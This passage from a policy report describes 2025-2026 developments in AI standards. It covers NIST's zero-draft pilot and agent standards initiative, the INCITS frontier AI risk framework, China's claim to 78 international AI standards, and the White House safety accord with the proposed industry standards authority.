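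That is a strong argument against letting an administration dictate the US position, but a much weaker one against federal funding. ANSI itself accepted federal funding for the July 2024 session and requested it for agencies' experts in 2025. Grants for research or participants' time would leave the vote with the INCITS committee, although officials could still steer the work by choosing what to fund.

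Neither side has much evidence about which approach produces better standards. NIST's global plan noted that most standards developers do not track the impact of their work after publication. Sales and downloads show that people have obtained a standard, but are weak evidence that they follow it or that it helps. A later report published by NIST proposed tracing how work on an AI standard is supposed to lead to results, then measuring each step before, during and after development.

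For now, the official division of labour remains close to ANSI's view. In March 2026, NIST still supported an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary approach" to international standards (NIST, 2026). But its "zero drafts" project also lets it shape standards earlier. NIST writes preliminary texts with public input, then submits them to private standards developers.

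## 2026: standards for agents and frontier AI

An international AI standard has up to 36 months to reach its final vote, and a developer can release several new models in that time. In March 2026, ASCET, a partnership between NIST and the standards developer ASTM International, released a survey of existing AI standards. Mohsen Seifi of ASTM, who led the work, said that AI was "advancing faster than the standards infrastructure" it needed, according to ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026). The survey found too few standards on bias, the origin and history of data, and how people interpret AI outputs. It recommended a more agile way of developing standards.

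In 2026 NIST tried to do more of the work before a standards committee took over, and INCITS started a national project on the risks of the most capable AI models.

### Standards for AI agents

An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools such as a browser or an email account, without waiting for a person to approve each step. NIST's CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, agents could already work alone for hours, but businesses might be slow to adopt them if they were unreliable or could not work with other systems.

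The initiative has three parts. Craig Schlenoff, who heads NIST's division for AI research, measurement and standards, gave more detail in July. The table combines the announcement with Schlenoff (2026), in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*:

| Part | What NIST plans to do |
|---|---|
| Industry standards | Hold technical meetings, look for gaps, write voluntary guidelines that standards developers can use, and maintain US leadership on agents in international bodies |
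| Open protocols | Find out what prevents agents from working together, and invest in open-source protocols, the shared rules by which agents exchange messages |
| Research | Study how to establish an agent's identity, and develop better security tests |

The work on identity has gone furthest. If an employee asks an agent to book a trip, and the agent passes the payment to another company's agent, the second company needs to know whom the first agent represents and whether the employee allowed it to spend the money. NIST published a concept paper on such problems in February and received more than 600 emails about it. People wanted NIST to build on existing protocols, show how agents could work across organisations that do not automatically trust each other, and explain how one agent can delegate to another. In July NIST had yet to summarise this feedback and define the project. It plans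 to produce a practice guide with example designs that developers could draw on, but the guide would not be a consensus standard.

In July, Schlenoff stated that no consensus standards for agents yet existed, though organisations that use agents can still apply general standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. The initiative is unlikely to have produced an international standard for agents by early December. At ISO, the ballots on a proposal and an enquiry draft, plus the shortest committee comment period, normally take 32 weeks, which would leave about ten of the weeks since February for writing the text. A standards developer outside ISO could move faster.

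ANSI held a conference on AI and quantum technology in Denver on July 29, as part of its annual Innovation Summit. According to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), speakers wanted a coordinated set of standards for agents that built on organisations' existing security programmes, rather than one new framework. They warned that attackers can target the tools an agent uses, the software that assigns work to it, and the messages it exchanges with other agents. They also thought current frameworks fell short on privacy, identity and permission when several agents work in a chain.

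Building on existing programmes saves time, but it may carry over assumptions that no longer fit. Schlenoff described governance designed for older predictive systems as "brittle" when applied to agents. A company can probably extend its rules on passwords and access to cover an agent, but a rule that a person reviews every recommendation is harder to extend because agents are meant to act without that review.

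### How a zero draft becomes a standard

NIST began its zero drafts pilot in March 2025. People had told it that AI standards needed to come faster and also to draw on a wider range of expertise, two aims that usually conflict. NIST set out this process:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which ones to prioritise, how to define them and what material to use.
2. For each topic it selects, NIST publishes a concept paper that outlines a possible standard.
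3. NIST takes comments, writes a draft and revises it after further comments.
4. NIST submits the result to a standards developer as a proposal for a formal project.

The developer's members can then change the text, and NIST expects that they will. The process leaves open which developer will receive each draft.

Anyone can comment by email without paying membership fees or attending monthly meetings, which removes some of the barriers that keep small organisations out of INCITS. Small organisations have less influence after the handover, though, because a committee can undo a change that an advocacy group won during the public stage, and the group may not have a seat on it.

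It is less clear that the process saves time. NIST took about 16 months after launching the pilot to produce its first full draft, which is almost half the time ISO allows for a whole project. A zero draft will shorten the total time only if the committee accepts most of it.

The first full draft, released in July 2026, provides templates for documenting AI models and datasets for the public. A hospital comparing two models could use the documentation to look up the same information about each. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) pointed out that the templates could help organisations that lack the resources to design their own. NIST took comments until September 16 for the next version, which it said might be final.

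The other draft covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which together check whether a system works as intended and meets its users' needs. It will help organisations plan their tests but will not focus on particular test methods. Schlenoff said in July that NIST had released both zero drafts for comment, but on July 30 NIST listed only an outline for testing, and the next day ANSI called the documentation text the pilot's first document. Schlenoff was probably counting the testing outline, which was already public in September 2025, before the full documentation draft came out. NIST had not released a full testing draft by the end of July.

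### The companies' comments on testing

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, commented on the testing outline on September 12, 2025. It contrasted general-purpose models with software that looks for pneumonia in X-rays (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). The X-ray software takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so testers know roughly what it can do and how it can fail. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and its developer cannot specify all its abilities and risks in advance.

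The Forum therefore asked NIST for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, based partly on methods its members already used. It also wanted NIST to distinguish a model from a finished product built on it, because the product may have extra safeguards and behave differently. For risks such as biological weapons, it wanted the standard to explain how developers should bring in specialists with laboratory experience.

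The Forum's most debatable request was for more on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. This measure sensibly excludes the risk from facts already in textbooks, but the Forum would count other AI applications among those other tools. If five companies in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can report a small marginal risk even though the total increase is large. A standard could prevent this by also requiring a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI.

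The Forum recommended taking the testing draft to SC 42, so that the guidance would extend existing international standards and apply across borders.

### The INCITS project on frontier AI

On June 16, 2026, ANSI invited people to join a new INCITS project, *Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. It covers risks to public safety and security from the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, including AI that helps create cyber or biological threats. The framework is meant to cover every stage of managing these risks, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

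ANSI printed the project's number as "INCITS 594202x", almost certainly INCITS 594-202x with the hyphen missing. ANSI's notices use "-202x" for proposed standards that have no publication year yet. The project was at an early stage in June, when INCITS was looking for participants from industry, government, universities and civil society, and ANSI gave no date for a draft.

In the announcement, Rohit Israni, chair of the INCITS AI committee, said the framework would provide "essential guardrails" for risks unique to frontier AI, and Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, said it would help risk management keep pace with the technology. Meserole was also due to moderate the Denver session on the subject, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley.

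#### What the framework could build on

After a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and legislators have started to include such frameworks in reporting requirements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared company frameworks with international risk management standards and found that each could strengthen the other in places. The company frameworks could add specific mechanisms to the standards, including capability thresholds and events that trigger new tests.

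A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must act, such as by adding safeguards or delaying a release. Developers can choose the threshold through threat modelling, which means working out who might cause a particular harm, what steps they would have to take, and where they would probably get stuck. For a biological weapon, the hardest step might be a laboratory technique that few people know. If tests show that a model can guide a beginner through that technique, the model has crossed the threshold.

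ANSI reported that speakers in Denver discussed how these methods can substitute for data that does not yet exist. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires from past fires, but nobody has a comparable record of disasters caused by advanced AI. The methods are only as good as the threat model behind them, so an AI model can pass every test and still be dangerous if attackers find a route that the developer did not consider.

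The speakers also discussed how to write requirements that will last. A standard that names today's best test may soon be out of date, but if it only requires "appropriate" tests, a company can choose an easy one. The committee could put lasting duties in the standard and test methods in a separate document that it updates more often. That would help only if the standard required companies to use the current methods.

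Certification raises a similar problem, because an auditor may approve a system that the developer changes a week later. The Denver speakers wanted to modernise conformity assessment for systems that update and retrain. An auditor could check both the version on sale and how the company decides when an update needs new tests. This would cost less than fully auditing every update, but the auditor would have to trust the company to notice important changes.

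The word "framework" in the title suggests a process standard like ISO/IEC 42001. It could require every developer to set thresholds but let each one choose the levels. Outsiders could then see whether a developer had followed its own policy. Agreeing on common limits would be much harder, both scientifically and commercially.

#### Whether it will go to SC 42

ANSI announced a national project without mentioning SC 42. An organisation that starts work on an American National Standard normally notifies ANSI and explains why the project is needed. NIST's own procedures for such standards (NIST, 2025) require the notice to include any intention to submit the text to ISO, the IEC or JTC 1. People with a direct interest then have 30 days to respond, according to ANSI's project notices.

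The United States could later move the text to SC 42 fairly easily, because the INCITS AI committee already sets the US position there. The committee would propose the text through ANSI, and if SC 42's members voted to start a project, other countries could rewrite the text.

Starting with an American standard avoids that negotiation and may be quicker. But companies would still have to meet different requirements in Europe or Asia, which is why the Forum preferred SC 42 for testing guidance. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) described a similar trade-off. It rated a small group of like-minded countries high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and treated SC 42 as an example of a more inclusive approach. It suggested the approaches could coexist. INCITS could therefore write a first version and use experience with it to support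 an international proposal.

#### Expertise and conflicts of interest

Developers of frontier models know how their models behave before release, which tests give unreliable results and which safeguards fail. A standards committee needs this information, and a committee without developers could easily write requirements that nobody can carry out. But developers also have a financial interest in thresholds that their next model will not cross, and companies made up most of the INCITS AI committee's listed membership in 2024.

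Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, made a related objection to company-led standards in October 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen predicted that companies left to themselves would measure only a few things, such as whether AI can improve itself, whether it has dangerous cyber or biological abilities, and whether people can control it. Security agencies might also want to know whether a model can work out classified information, and civil society groups might worry about leaks of personal data or harm to children.

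Nguyen was writing about a separate body the companies might set up, not about INCITS. INCITS's rules on objections and appeals give dissenters more protection, but only if they take part. The project's title also limits it to risks "unique" to frontier AI, so ordinary privacy breaches may be outside its scope even if many privacy advocates join.

Outside experts could correct some of the imbalance, and the Berkeley centre's place in the Denver session is a good sign. Independent test results would help more. If CAISI or university researchers could show how often a safeguard fails, the committee could set a requirement without relying on the developer's estimate.

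### China's 78 standards

China has also been promoting its work on international AI standards. On November 24, 2026, its market regulator announced that China had led the development of 78 such standards, according to People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Twenty-nine are general standards on subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 apply to particular sectors, such as manufacturing and cities.

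The 78 standards that China "led" include some that are unfinished, and leading a standard does not mean writing it alone. Fu (2026) wrote in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, a Chinese-language report on the same briefing, that China took the lead in developing the 29 general standards, but used weaker wording, closer to "coordinating and promoting", for the other 49. One of Fu's examples, a standard on AI in city management, had only just been approved as a project. Others were complete, including the first part of a series on using AI to predict when industrial equipment will need maintenance.

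A country usually leads an ISO project by proposing it or by supplying its editor or the convenor of its working group, though ISO has no formal "leading country" status.

The closest US figure comes from October 2024, when SC 42 re-appointed its project editors and Americans held two of the posts. That figure covers one role in one committee, while China's covers work across ISO and the IEC, so comparing them does not show how far ahead China is. A fair comparison would need a list of each country's projects and a single definition of leadership. Even then, both countries could claim the same standard. For example, China led ISO/IEC 5259-4, on data quality, but the United States convenes SC 42's working group on data.

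How that standard is used may matter more than the total. Fu reported that a deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said EU bodies had adopted it as a technical reference for checking whether AI systems comply with rules. If so, a Chinese-led project now affects how European assessors judge AI products.

China is also working on risks from generative AI. Its regulator said it had developed a guideline with several other countries and called the guideline the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. That claim depends on how one defines governance, since SC 42 was already amending its terminology for generative AI in 2024. If China's proposal advances first, other countries could settle some of the basic concepts before an American text on frontier risks reaches SC 42.

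### The White House accord and a proposed standards authority

In the United States, the companies were also considering an organisation of their own, an idea that first had support inside the government. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet the safety of AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The idea was modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Officials circulated a draft executive order to create the regulator, but it stalled, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported.

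On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). People familiar with the plan told The Information that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Its proposed name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

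Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House on September 29, two weeks after OpenAI's statement. They promised internal controls on their models, outside evaluations and review by an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no announced mechanism to enforce it. Nguyen pointed out that the accord also encourages the companies to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

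On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official use and asked Congress to write the term into law, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order covers official documents and communications. The order does not bind ISO or INCITS, so federal experts may have to use one term in their agencies and another in standards committees.

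The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Nguyen expected the task force's head, Jay Clayton, to implicitly allow the companies to set up a self-regulatory body. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA.

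That oversight is a major difference between FINRA and the companies' plan. FINRA also has thousands of members, and its board includes public-interest directors. Nguyen proposed that an AI body admit hospitals, banks and public-interest groups and let them take unresolved objections to a government overseer. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) called for binding enforcement or federal oversight to back the accord. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) drew on the history of financial crises to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role alongside public regulation. Gadinis's *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) favored independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator under White House control.

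ANSI has no known role in the accord or the planned authority, and neither has a public link to the INCITS project. The authority would need ANSI accreditation to publish American National Standards. But it could write its own rules without ANSI, and Circular A-119 would still let federal agencies use them.
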